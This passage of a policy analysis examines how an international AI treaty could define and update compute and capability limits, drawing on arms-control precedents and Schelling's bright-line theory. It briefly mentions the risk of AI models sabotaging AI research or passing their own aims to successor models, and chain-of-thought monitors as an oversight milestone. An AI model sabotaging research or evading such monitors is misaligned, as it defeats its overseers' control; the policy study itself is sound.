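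Under a moving line, a state gives up roughly the same thing every year, which is early access. A hospital in a state bound by the 10-point line could have used a model as good as GPT-5 starting in April 2026. This promise is much easier to sell at home than a permanent ban, but it also commits the state to staying behind for good. The non-nuclear-weapon states at least got the disarmament clause in Article VI, and a state always eight months behind would presumably want something similar.

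A ban on every model within 10 points of the leader also has a logical problem, because it includes the leader's own model. If all states deleted their forbidden models, the best remaining model would become the new leader, and the ban would then cover every model within 10 points of that one. A moving line of this type therefore makes sense only if some state is exempt, which brings back the NPT's two classes of state.

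The exempt state would also control what the law prohibits in other states. If its companies kept their best model secret, the line would stay low and other states would have to give up more than they had agreed to. This worry is realistic because OpenAI's own chart of its progress, which Zvi describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. The treaty would need to specify whether such a model counts, and an inspector would need access to test it.

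AI Futures Project suggests that models be at least nine months old before they are used in AI research, which avoids some of this. On the present trend, the delay would be worth about 10.5 points, close to the 10-point line. Nobody would have to identify a leader, and the rule would bind the leader like everyone else. The project also wants to delay the point at which a model can sabotage AI research or pass its own aims on to the next model. But the rule restricts only how companies use a new model, so they could still build it. It would also stop a company that is far behind from using a new model in AI research, even if the model is weak compared with everyone else's.

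The choice between a fixed and a moving line depends mostly on what the parties fear. If they fear that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a fixed line fits better, because the danger does not shrink when a rival builds a better model, and a moving line would legalise that ability after about eight months. A moving line fits better if each government mainly fears that the other will gain a decisive lead, since only relative position matters then. Hacking falls between these cases because an old model becomes less dangerous once defenders have used newer ones to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, but only for owners who install the repairs.

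A fixed line seems better for a ban, because a state can hardly keep a promise whose content changes every seven weeks. A moving line is better for deciding which developers must report their work or admit inspectors. A mistake in that decision creates some paperwork, and the steady count that Kumar and Manning forecast would help inspectors plan.

### A fixed ceiling with a scheduled review

A treaty could combine a fixed and a moving definition by setting a ceiling and agreeing on when to reconsider it. Finke recommends a five-year agreement with a compute ceiling. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the ceiling. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

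Five years is a long time at the present pace. If the parties froze at Astra's 167 and an outsider somehow kept to the trend, it would be 70 points ahead by the first review, against the 41 points between GPT-4 and Astra. Finke assumes that the states outside are far behind, which makes so large a gap unlikely. The ceiling would also weaken from within, because it is set in FLOP. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall

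3⁵ = 243-fold

before the parties met to reconsider. An annual review would reduce that to threefold, but the parties would then have to reopen the most contentious number in the treaty every year. Finke adds that companies which expect a limit to lapse on a known date can spend the time before it preparing to expand.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a ceiling that isn't tied to a date. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%, and a model at 0.76 gives it about 47%.

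Developers would promise not to pass a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, and further limits would follow. As an example of a milestone, Pachocki gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones, and this is an argument for stopping before that range.

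A fixed limit has an advantage over a moving one because one company's progress cannot raise it for everyone. But perplexity is a doubtful measure to base it on. Zvi objects that perplexity covers only pre-training, and he reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are 27 points apart on Epoch's index. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 could therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress, most of it from post-training.

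The scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures its own on a private sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and models that split text into tokens differently will score differently on the same sample. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection and that Pachocki named no first limit. Pachocki also did not specify who would verify the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

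With either design, the parties have to decide what happens to the ceiling if they cannot agree at the review. If it lapses, the state that most wants to race ahead can end it by refusing every compromise until the deadline. If it stays in force, the most cautious state can keep it there indefinitely, so the others will probably want easier withdrawal terms before they sign. Keeping the ceiling is the safer default when the danger may be irreversible, even though some states will demand more in return for accepting it.

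## Updating the definition through technical bodies

A new training method can weaken the ceiling at any time, but scheduled reviews can change it only at set intervals. Other treaties have handled this kind of problem by keeping the prohibition in the main text and putting the numbers or lists in an annex, which a smaller group can change without fresh ratification. The procedures for changing an annex differ in how long they take and whether a change binds a state that objects.

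### Why ordinary amendment is too slow

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 can be changed through a slow procedure or a fast one. Under Article XV, any party may propose an ordinary amendment, but a conference considers it only if a third of the parties support doing so within 30 days. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, with none against. Every state that voted for it must also ratify it, with no deadline. With 193 parties, that means at least 97 ratifications, and one slow parliament can delay the amendment for everyone.

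The NPT's amendment clause is even harder to use because it requires the agreement of all five nuclear-weapon states. Scher and colleagues note that the parties have never amended the treaty. An NPT amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. If an AI treaty copied this rule, its parties could end up with different compute ceilings.

Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a new ceiling that took two years to ratify would be nine times too high when it took effect. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for the parties to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year and another for revisions as often as "every couple of months", neither of which would work if each change needed ratification.

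### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons list

The convention's fast procedure covers technical changes to its annexes, including all changes to the lists of chemicals that inspectors monitor. Any party may propose one. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and an Executive Council of member states makes a recommendation within 90. If the council recommends the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, the parties have approved it. It takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies them. Leaving out any time spent on paperwork, an unopposed change therefore takes up to

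90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days

If even one party objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. If approved, the change binds every party, including the one that objected.

The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied. None of them was on the convention's lists, which had not changed since 1997.

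Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed the addition on 16 October 2018. The council recommended it on 14 January 2019, and Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own package of five additions, which the council voted to reject in February, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of the five did not meet the requirements for the list.

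On 9 April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia revised its package, and the parties adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. That was 600 days after the first proposal, so the objections delayed the changes by about eight months. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, it falls sixfold in 600 days.

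The delay did less harm than it might have because Novichoks were already illegal. Article II of the convention, in the text NTI publishes, defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. The lists determine only what states must declare and inspectors must check, and according to the OPCW text they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The new entries cover whole families of chemicals, so a chemist cannot escape them by slightly lengthening a carbon chain. But in August 2020, about two months after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on any list. According to Kelle, the agent combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just added.

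A treaty that bans training runs above a numerical threshold offers much less protection when the threshold is out of date, because runs below it remain lawful until it changes. The MIRI draft's ban on activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence might help, but it is far vaguer than a rule about poisons.

### Binding a minority under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets its parties speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposed "adjustment" at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries with special terms and the other parties. The adjustment then binds all parties, usually from six months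 after the official notice.

The double majority was added later. According to an amendment published by the UN Environment Programme, the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This favoured the biggest consumers. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice between weighting votes by computing power and requiring separate majorities of states with and without large data centres.

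Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken somewhat more than six months to take effect. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that the parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995 and that it took effect on 5 August 1996. An earlier set, from November 1992, took ten months, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. A drafter should allow well over a year, including the notice period.

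Adjustments made the bargain much stricter. The 1987 text required industrial countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it controlled. The adjusted text required them to cut that use to 75% below the 1986 level by 1994 and end it by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

But to control a new chemical, the parties must adopt a formal amendment rather than an adjustment, as they did in Kigali in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons. Under the same rule, parties to an AI agreement could lower a training ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP by vote, but a new limit on inference would need ratification.

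### Suppliers, the IAEA's board and the European Commission

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of governments that export nuclear equipment, updates its control lists by consensus. The lists are not legally binding, so each government must write any change into its own export rules. No state is forced to accept a change, but any member can block one, so the lists change only as fast as the most reluctant member allows.

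The IAEA's statute names the main materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion and lets the agency's Board of Governors add others by majority vote. Under the model safeguards agreement, however, an addition applies to a state only once that state accepts it. When the board considered neptunium, which could also fuel a bomb, it settled for lighter monitoring instead of adding neptunium to the list.

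The European Union can move faster. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold by a "delegated act", a form of secondary law. Scholefield and colleagues attribute this power to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a few months. It then applies in every member state, including those whose governments opposed it. EU members accept this partly because a shared parliament and court stand behind the rule, and an agreement between the United States and China would have neither.

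### The MIRI draft's thirty-day rule

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body led by a director-general would propose routine changes to the limits, and each member of an Executive Council could veto them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China.

The director-general could also act alone if waiting would pose a security risk. An emergency change could cover the FLOP thresholds, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. It would take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either country could refuse.

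Article III does not say whether the director-general may reissue the same emergency change once it lapses. It also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could arguably cancel an emergency change on its first day. A drafter who wants to guarantee the full 30 days would need to write that into the article.

The United States and China also control the treaty's main text. Amendments take effect when the council agrees, and other parties may only recommend them. The two countries could therefore rewrite the treaty after a state had joined, without that state's consent.

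*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads this power more widely. It has the same 30-day rule, but its council has 15 member states and none has a veto. If the members cannot agree on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could lower the ceiling for the whole world over American and Chinese objections, and it is hard to imagine either country signing a treaty that allows this.

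| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | Time to take effect | Does it bind an objector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: ordinary amendment | Any party | A majority of all parties, with no vote against | No limit | A vote against blocks it |
| Chemical weapons: change to a list | Any party | The council, or the conference if a party objects | About 360 days; 600 for Novichok | Yes |
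| Montreal Protocol: adjustment | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | Over a year | Yes |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group: change to a list | Any member | All members | Not fixed | An objection blocks it |
| IAEA: new material | The board | The board, by majority | Not fixed | Only if the state accepts |
| EU: compute threshold | The Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | A few months | Yes |
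| MIRI draft: emergency change | The director-general | The director-general, then the United States and China | At once, for 30 days | Yes, except those two |
| Book version: emergency change | The director-general | The director-general, then a majority of the council | At once, for 30 days | Yes |

### A tenfold saving in compute

If someone discovered a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual compute, the technical body would have to divide each of the MIRI draft's limits by ten to keep them as strict as before.

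| Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Ban on post-training runs | 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Start of monitoring | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100s | 1.6 H100s |

If nothing changed, the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could train in 73 days a model that used to take two years:

10²³ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

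The technical body would first have to check the claim. It could train one model the old way with 10²² FLOP and another the new way with 10²¹. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish both in about three hours. If the models scored about the same, the new method would save roughly tenfold in compute at that size, though the saving might differ in a larger run. The director-general could probably issue the new limits within a week.

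The lower FLOP limits would apply at once. A company planning a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have to cancel it. A company halfway through an approved run of that size would presumably have to stop too, although the treaty should make this explicit. That company could resume after a month if the change lapsed, so it would have a strong reason to lobby its government to let it lapse.

The new cluster limit could not work that quickly. When the agreement first takes effect, the draft gives states 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. An emergency change would expire after a quarter of that time, before states had dealt with the smaller clusters it covered. Meanwhile, someone who had started a secret run on 16 chips when the method appeared would have done

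(1.58 × 10¹⁶) × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 4.1 × 10²² FLOP

by day 30, about two-fifths of what the new model needs. Even a change that both countries went on to approve might not catch this run before it finished on day 73. The treaty could give cluster limits a longer emergency period, perhaps 180 days, and require owners to report their chips within the first week.

If the United States or China refused approval, the old limits would return. If the treaty had only the Chemical Weapons Convention's fast procedure, an unopposed change would take effect after about 360 days, enough time for nearly five of these secret runs in a row, and the Novichok timetable would leave enough time for eight.

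### Consent, courts, experts and vetoes

Any fast procedure for updating the definition can bind a state to limits it never accepted. A government might ratify a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and find itself under one of 10²² a few years later. Defenders can answer that the state also accepted the procedure, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. This is a good answer when a state can foresee roughly how far the rule might move and can leave if it moves too far. But few governments would regard leaving the MIRI draft's agreement as a real choice, because withdrawal takes 12 months and the departing state must disable or surrender its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

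A treaty could meet much of this objection by fixing a formula in advance:

new ceiling = old ceiling ÷ measured saving in compute

States would ratify the formula, and the technical body would supply only the measurement. The treaty could also require a vote of all parties before the total reduction exceeded a factor of, say, 100.

Domestic courts may also refuse to enforce a rule that an international body makes after the treaty is concluded. In *NRDC v. EPA*, an environmental group argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more use of the pesticide methyl bromide than a decision of the Montreal Protocol's parties permitted. A federal appeals court held that such decisions were not law that American courts could enforce, and said that treating them as law would raise constitutional problems. The case concerned a decision about exemptions, so it did not settle the status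 of the protocol's binding adjustments.

A legislature can solve much of this problem in advance. Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, and the act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out schedule if the parties speed up theirs. A law implementing an AI treaty could similarly direct a regulator to adopt new FLOP limits. The regulator would need emergency powers, because a normal rulemaking would take far longer than 30 days.

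The experts might not be neutral. Many of the people best able to judge a training method work for AI companies, or may want to later, and those companies would benefit from a higher ceiling. Scher and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, that overzealous officials might impose needless restrictions. Publishing the tests behind each change would help with both biases, since other laboratories could repeat the tests.

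The Novichok case is somewhat encouraging. OPCW staff judged whether each chemical met the criteria, governments made the decision, and Russia revised its package after the staff found fault with it. But unlike a chemical's structure, an AI model's score can depend heavily on the test setup.

The veto is the hardest problem to solve. Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a strength, because neither country can relax the limits alone under short-term pressure. But a fixed FLOP ceiling becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, so a government that wanted looser limits would only have to withhold its approval for lowering the ceiling.

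The treaty could instead keep an emergency change in force until both countries agreed to cancel it. That would give the director-general enormous power, and either country might be stuck with a mistake. Combining this rule with the formula would reduce the risk. A country could then challenge the measurement and demand a new test, but could not restore the old ceiling just because it preferred it.

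### Whether tightening is fair

A state does not necessarily give up more when the FLOP ceiling is lowered. If a method cuts the compute needed for training tenfold and the ceiling also falls tenfold, the state can still train the same models at a tenth of the cost.

This holds only for models that benefit from the new method. If the method improves language models but not weather forecasting, a weather model that takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train would become illegal without becoming more dangerous. A hospital with 12 H100s would also come under monitoring for the first time, even if it never used the method. The Montreal Protocol handled similar cases by exempting essential uses, and it let producers keep making limited amounts of CFCs for developing countries until 2010. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for medical technology and other safe uses, but either the United States or China can veto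 them. An automatic exception for existing narrow models would be fairer.

Widening the restrictions on research differs from changing a FLOP limit because it takes away something the state was free to do when it joined. The MIRI draft lets the director-general make both changes under the same emergency power. A 30-day restriction may be reasonable if a dangerous method is about to spread, but a permanent one adds to what every party gives up, so a conference of all the parties should decide on it, as one did on the Novichok additions.

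Fairness also requires a way to loosen the limits. Better safety methods or stronger network defences might make a higher ceiling acceptable, but the draft's emergency power applies only when inaction "poses a security risk", which will rarely justify raising a limit. It is reasonable to loosen limits more slowly than to tighten them, because a state can wait a few months for a useful model but may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous one. The technical body should still have to report every year on whether the ceiling could safely rise. Otherwise, a state that accepted a temporary limit would have no assurance that anyone was considering when to lift it.

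## Keeping the line when it is tested in small steps

Even if a limit is current and inspectors can check it, other governments still have to respond when a state goes slightly over it. A slight excess usually does little harm and a confrontation has serious downsides, so governments are tempted to let it pass, and a patient state can take advantage of this.

### Where expectations meet

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Schelling (1980) describes asking people to match a partner's answer without communicating. Asked to pick heads or tails, 36 chose heads and six chose tails. Asked where and when to meet someone in New York City, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. It stands out enough that each person expects the other to choose it and to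 expect the same.

Schelling thought focal points also matter when people can talk. In most negotiations, each side would accept a range of outcomes rather than fail to agree, so each needs a stopping point that the other will believe is final. Someone who has demanded 60% and retreats to 50% can hold firm there, but if they retreat to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep retreating.

Round numbers have some of this pull, but there are often several to choose from. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same amount of money, all but three chose a power of ten, yet only 12 agreed on $1,000,000. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has the same weakness. Existing laws and guidelines already use 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and if the parties abandoned 10²⁴, the next obvious ceiling would be ten times higher.

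### Why "none" is easier to hold than "a little"

Schelling's best example of a difference in kind is poison gas, which the main European powers did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Each side could expect the other to settle on "no gas" without guesswork. A rule permitting "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Allowing it only against soldiers, or only for defenders, might have made sense, but neither side could count on the other to choose the same rule.

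He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. They come in a continuous range of sizes, so no one size is an obvious place to draw the line. He concluded that limits of this kind must be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". Crossing such a limit is dramatic, and both sides know that they may not find another. The zero-yield rule for nuclear tests has this advantage over a limit of 500 tonnes.

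The strength of such a line depends on what governments expect of each other, and their conduct can change those expectations. Schelling suggested that a government wanting to weaken the special status of nuclear weapons could use nuclear explosives to move earth in poorer countries. Instead, as Sokolski recounts, no state asked for the peaceful explosions that the NPT had promised, and governments gradually came to treat any nuclear explosion as a violation of an unwritten norm.

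A simple limit may also be wasteful, as Schelling acknowledged. The AI equivalent of "no gas" is "no training", which is impractical, so most drafters have to allow some training and define which training that is.

Schelling was mainly describing rivals who could not negotiate openly. Treaty parties can write a number down, which makes it a stronger focal point. But when one party slightly exceeds the number, the others again have to guess which of them will treat the excess as serious.

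### How small steps wear a promise away

Salami tactics exploit that uncertainty. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when Hungary's communist leader, Mátyás Rákosi, boasted of getting rival parties to cut off their own members like slices of salami.

Schelling illustrates the method in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a later book, with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with feet in the water, then stands up, then wades. Each move differs so little from the last that the parent never sees a clear point at which to object, and soon the child is swimming out of sight.

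A state can also test a commitment while pretending not to. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if anyone resists, it says the incident was an accident. If nobody does, it repeats the act on a larger scale and cites the first one as a precedent. Slantchev, in *Credible Commitments*, imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin this way. Troops arrive to calm a border clash, then cut the road to the city, then offer to supply its people, and the West cannot clearly call any of these steps an invasion.

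A related tactic is the fait accompli, in which a state takes what it wants and leaves its rival to decide whether to fight over it. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, Altman (2017) counted 112 such land seizures between 1918 and 2016. His newer book covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024. According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, it finds that large conquests have declined while small seizures have persisted, and that miscalculated ones have started many wars. Few of the seizures are salami tactics in the strict sense, since states seldom take one small piece after another from the same neighbour.

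A finished training run is also a fait accompli, because the weights exist and someone may have copied them. Schelling distinguishes between deterring an act and compelling someone to reverse it, which is usually harder. A demand to stop is clear, but a demand to go back has to specify how far. Inspectors avoid that problem if they halt a run before it crosses the ceiling.

### When it pays to punish the first step

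Suppose a state plans to exceed a limit in ten steps, each of which harms a rival by 2. The rival can punish the state, but doing so harms the rival itself by 10. Punishment stops all later steps but does not undo earlier ones.

If the rival judges each step separately, it will never pay 10 to respond to harm worth 2. It lets every step pass and ends up with harm worth 20. If it knows after the first step that nine more will follow, punishing the state saves

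9 × 2 = 18

which is more than 10. A delay reduces the saving. After four steps punishment still prevents harm worth 12, but after six it prevents only 8, so it is no longer worth the cost. A government that waits for certainty may get it too late to have any reason to act.

The rival seldom knows the whole plan. If *p* is the probability that the first step will lead to the other nine, punishment pays when

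*p* × 18 > 10

or when *p* is above about 56%. A recognised line helps because crossing it reveals more about what a state intends. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of states that edge past a vague limit mean to continue, compared with 80% of those that deliberately cross a clear one. The expected savings are 5.4 and 14.4, so only the second is worth punishing.

A clear line also helps allies act together. Sanctions work poorly when one country imposes them alone, and each government will hesitate unless it expects the others to join. Schelling makes a similar point about revolts, which need a signal so plain that everyone knows everyone else has understood it.

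The model depends on some strong assumptions. If punishment does not stop the violator, the loss of 10 achieves nothing. If the rival can respond to a small step with an equally small penalty, it may not need a bright line. For example, when French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy against Allied plans in 1945, President Truman stopped issuing new supplies to the French army until they left, which avoided a fight between allies. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly respond to a small violation by suspending a few chip deliveries.

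### When the crossing is a mistake

The argument is weakest when honest states cross the line by accident. Suppose four developers exceed a training ceiling, but only one does so as the first of ten steps. Then *p* is 25%, the expected saving is 4.5, and punishing all four would be a mistake even though the line is clear.

Schelling notes that no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. But if governments excuse every accident, states that cheat will claim that their violations were accidents.

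A treaty can partly separate accidental overruns from deliberate ones by asking the state to give up what it gained. A developer that overran by mistake could stop, report the run and let inspectors delete the latest version of the model. This would set an honest developer back a few days but defeat the purpose of a deliberate overrun. A refusal would then be stronger evidence of the state's intentions than the overrun itself. This works only if inspectors control the copies of the model, and it would require an exception to the MIRI draft's presumption about unauthorised runs.

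### Iran's enrichment after 2019

The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the cap in stages.

The last column of the table shows how much of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% is complete at each level. Engineers measure this with the function

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

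where *x* is the share of uranium-235. If *f* is the natural uranium used per kilogram of product and *w* is the waste, the work per kilogram is *V*(product) + *w* × *V*(waste) − *f* × *V*(natural uranium). The table compares the work per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product, assuming that the waste contains 0.3%.

| Enrichment | Year Iran reached it | Main response | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
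| 3.67% | Limit in the deal | None needed | 59% |
| 4.5% | 2019 | European protests, then the deal's dispute procedure | 65% |
| 20% | 2021 | Condemnation, then talks on reviving the deal | 89% |
| 60% | 2021 | More condemnation while the talks continued | 97% |
| 90% | No public evidence that Iran produced a stock | Israel attacked in 2025 without waiting for this level | 100% |

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes less than 3% of the total work needed to reach 90%. More than half of the total is already done by the time the uranium reaches the lawful limit.

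The 3.67% limit was precise, and inspectors could tell when Iran exceeded it. It still failed as a bright line, partly because only the agreement distinguished 3.67% from 4%, and the United States had already left the agreement. Iran presented its steps as a response to that withdrawal. Washington had also restored its main sanctions before the first step, so it had fewer penalties left to threaten. The IAEA's 20% boundary for highly enriched uranium did not stop Iran either.

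American officials were vague about where their own line was. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch" and his envoy's warning about advances that came "too close for comfort". In August 2024, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* was still urging Washington to declare a red line and enforce it.

The United States and Israel had also disagreed about what to forbid. Hymans and Gratias contrast President Obama's line, which forbade an Iranian nuclear weapon, with Prime Minister Netanyahu's, which forbade the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's line amounts to treating a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as practically a bomb. By that standard, Iran was far over the line by June 2025, when its stock contained more than ten significant quantities, but it had not crossed Obama's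 line.

The 90% level may have had some force. In 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to nearly 84%, and Iran described them as an unintended fluctuation instead of claiming a right to produce them. But we can't tell whether Iran stayed below 90% because of the line or because a large stock at 60% suited it as a bargaining position. Staying below 90% also did not protect Iran from an Israeli attack. The finished bomb is the best candidate for a bright line, since Iran continued to deny wanting one.

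Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thought early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb had focused too much on a single red line, and that a preference for tangible indicators drew attention away from a state's goals. Iran's steps after 2019 partly support him. Enriching to 4.5% could have been preparation for a weapon or pressure to get sanctions lifted, and no one could tell which from the percentage alone.

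### Small steps past an AI limit

A training run of 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP is no more alarming than one of 0.95 × 10²⁴, and the 30% error that the EU allows in its estimates is larger than the difference between them. But if each unpunished run becomes the precedent for another that is 10% larger, then after 24 such increases

1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8

and the ceiling has risen almost tenfold. War on the Rocks proposes that parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. They could also make concealment the more serious offence. A developer that declares a run and slightly exceeds the limit has made an error of degree, while one that hides a large run has done something different in kind.

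A lawful model that its developer keeps improving is harder to deal with. If each update adds half a point on Epoch's capabilities index, nobody will notice a single update, but 28 of them add 14 points, about a year of recent progress at the frontier. Examiners should compare each version with the one they first approved, not with last month's. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* similarly argues that clear red lines are much harder to draw when progress comes through many small improvements.

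Capability scores have an additional problem because they vary from test to test. Suppose the limit is 150, a model's true ability is 150.5 and the test has a standard error of one point. The model has about a 31% chance of scoring below 150. If its developer may submit it three times and keep the best result for its purposes, the chance that at least one score is below 150 is

1 − 0.69³ ≈ 67%

The treaty could require examiners to average all the scores.

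A ban on possessing a listed model comes closest to "no gas", because a state either has the file or does not. But a breach of that ban, like a run on undeclared chips, may be hard to detect even if it is clear in law.

Lawful changes to a ceiling can also weaken it. Finke envisions raising a compute limit in gradual steps as conditions improve. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but a number that rises every few months is a poor focal point. Fewer, larger increases, each decided openly, would be easier to distinguish from erosion.

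### What a disputed line costs before anyone crosses it

A vague promise is worth less than a clear one from the day it is signed. Suppose a government values its rival's restraint at 10 and its own sacrifice at 6, so that it gains 4 from a clear agreement. If the text is vague and the government thinks there is an even chance that the rival will interpret it in a way that lets it continue as before, the rival's promise is worth only 5. The government then expects to lose 1 from the agreement, even if the rival is sincere.

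A government that signs anyway will probably hedge. It might keep an idle data centre ready, hold a training team together or fund research just outside the agreement's wording. Its rival cannot easily distinguish these precautions from preparations to break out, so it takes precautions of its own. Both states then bear the burdens of the agreement as well as much of the race it was supposed to prevent.

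Concern for reputation cannot solve this problem if states disagree about what counts as a breach. Finke assumes that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to avoid the damage a violation would do to their reputations, since they could not simply switch off each other's development. But that damage is much smaller when the accused state can make a respectable argument that it did nothing wrong.

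Vagueness also weakens the reassurance that a compliant state needs. Schelling points out that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. A state that cannot tell whether it has complied cannot be sure that stopping will keep it safe, so it has less reason to hold back.

### The case for leaving the line vague

Vagueness helps governments reach agreement, as it did with the NPT, and a treaty with a few unclear terms may be better than none. But in an AI treaty, the unclear cases would include the strongest models.

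A second argument against precise limits is that they show states how far they can go. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that by naming enrichment above 90% as a decisive sign, the Obama administration gave the impression that it would tolerate other weapons-related work. But a vague limit tends to restrain the states that least need restraining, because a cautious government will stay well below where it thinks the line might be, while a bold one may go further and argue about it afterwards. Several clear limits would address Carnegie's concern better than one vague limit.

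Uncertainty about the response is easier to justify. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, deliberately left it unclear whether American forces would respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island held by Taiwan's government. Schelling thought a country that could not enforce every detail of a commitment might benefit from a reputation for occasionally reacting when it did not have to.

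The ten-step model shows why this can work. If the rival punishes one step in ten at random, its average cost per step is

0.1 × 10 = 1

which is less than the harm of 2. If each step gains the violator 1 and a punishment costs it 15, its expected penalty is 1.5 per step, so it does better to stop. The difficulty comes when the rival has to follow through, because it must then pay 10 over a step that did harm worth 2. Its parliament may refuse, and the random punishment may also fall on an honest mistake.

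An AI treaty could define the forbidden act precisely while leaving the strongest penalties to the parties' judgement. Any excess over the limit would automatically stop the run and bring in inspectors, whatever the developer's explanation. Governments could decide on sanctions after learning whether the developer had cooperated, and a state considering a small violation could not be sure of a small response.
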